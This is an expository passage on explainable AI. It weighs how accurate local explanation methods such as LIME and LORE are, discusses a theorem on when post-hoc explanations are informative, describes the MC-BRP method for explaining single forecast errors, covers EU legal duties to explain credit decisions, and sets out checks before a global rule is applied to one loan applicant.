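The main objection to the argument for local accuracy is that local methods often don't achieve it. LIME and LORE fit a simple model to a sample of inputs, as a global surrogate does, but over a smaller region. Local and global explanations may therefore differ in the standard they have to meet but only a little in how accurate they are.

An early test supports this objection. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE and compared its local trees with a single global tree. The table shows how often each matched the black box's prediction on the input being explained, averaged over random forests, support vector machines and neural networks.

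| Dataset | Local tree | Global tree |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| COMPAS | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| German credit | 92.5% | 88.0% |

The local trees were better by only 1 to 4.5 percentage points, but they were also shallower and so easier to read. In 6% to 9% of cases, a tree built to explain one decision predicted that decision incorrectly.

LORE also suggests changes meant to reverse a decision. In another test by Guidotti and colleagues, the black box gave the outcome LORE predicted for the changed input only 58.8% of the time. An applicant who followed such advice would often get another refusal. Each suggestion is the smallest change that crosses a boundary in the local tree, so it probably fails whenever the black box's own boundary is slightly further away.

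LIME still had this problem in the 2026 results from Koriche and colleagues, where all 160 of its explanations gave the wrong value for the network's output. The average gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across datasets, on a scale from −1 to +1. Most of these errors wouldn't change the label, since the gap was above 1 in only 7 of the 80 explanations for yes-or-no decisions.

Methods that require anchoring had no gap, so a local explanation can meet the standard for the output. Choosing features that determine the prediction is harder. Even the solver's relevance error reached 0.225 on one dataset, so more than a fifth of the neighbours it couldn't distinguish from the input got the other label.

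*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can be exactly right about an input and still reveal very little about the model. The paper starts with all the functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows, and keeps those that give the known output for the input. An explanation is *informative* if the functions that also match it form a less complex set, with complexity measured by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

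By this definition, the exact gradient at an input isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function. Such a function can have the right slope at the applicant's income and change in any direction a few euros away, so the functions that match the gradient are as flexible as before. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations, which give a changed input that gets a different output, and for SHAP and anchors applied to decision trees of unlimited depth.

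These explanations become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its trees are shallow or that its output can't change too quickly. They also become informative if they are guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input.

The definition concerns knowledge of the whole function, which may be more than an applicant needs. "With debts of 10,000, the network would have approved you" answers her question, and the bank can verify it by running the network once. The theorem becomes relevant if she pays her debts down to 10,000 but her income has changed slightly by the time she reapplies. The verified statement then no longer guarantees approval unless there is some limit on how the network behaves on similar inputs.

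### Explaining a single error

The same standard applies to explanations of a model's mistakes. An error tree gives the error rate for a group, but a user may want to know why one forecast was wrong. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) proposes a method for this, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP). It gives ranges of feature values within which the forecast would have been reasonable.

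Suppose a model predicts that a shop will sell 900 umbrellas in a week, and the shop sells 300. The explanation might be that the input had seven days of rain, and the forecast would have been reasonable with two or fewer. The manager can then check whether someone entered the weather incorrectly or the model gives rain too much weight. To test the explanation, the manager can change the input to two days of rain and run the model again. If the forecast stays at 900, the explanation is wrong, even if similar ranges work for other weeks.

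Lučić designed a user study to test how well people could interpret and act on the explanations. It included objective questions and subjective ones about attitudes, and it compared the attitudes of different types of stakeholders. Such a study can show whether people understand a range, but checking whether the range is right for a particular forecast requires running the model.

### Legal duties

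European law also treats explanations as claims about individual cases. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on an automated credit assessment in case C-203/22. It held that people can ask a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough. A rule that fits most refusals but wasn't used in the applicant's would seem not to meet this requirement.

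Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation for some decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods would be appropriate under the Act without additional information, such as a guarantee that the explanation holds in a region of the input space. They also note that people still disagree about how to interpret these laws.

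### Checks before applying a global rule to one person

Before the bank gives the income rule to an applicant as the reason for her refusal, it needs to check three things:

1. **The rule covers her.** This excludes the 60 applicants with high incomes and large debts.
2. **The rule matches the network's output for her.** This excludes the 60 applicants with low incomes whom the network approved.
3. **The rule's features matter for her.** The bank can raise her income to 30,000 in the data, leave everything else unchanged and run the network again. The decision changes for the 900 applicants without a guarantor, but not for the 40 with large debts.

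Changing one feature at a time can miss a real reason. The network would still refuse an applicant with a low income, no guarantor and large debts if only her income rose or only her debts fell. These two tests would wrongly suggest that neither income nor debt matters.

The bank therefore also needs to hold some features fixed and vary the others. A low income without a guarantor leads to refusal whatever the debts, and large debts lead to refusal whatever the income, so this applicant has two sufficient reasons and needs to hear both. If the network has many features, the bank can test only a sample of the combinations, so it should report how often the decision stayed the same instead of guaranteeing that it always does.
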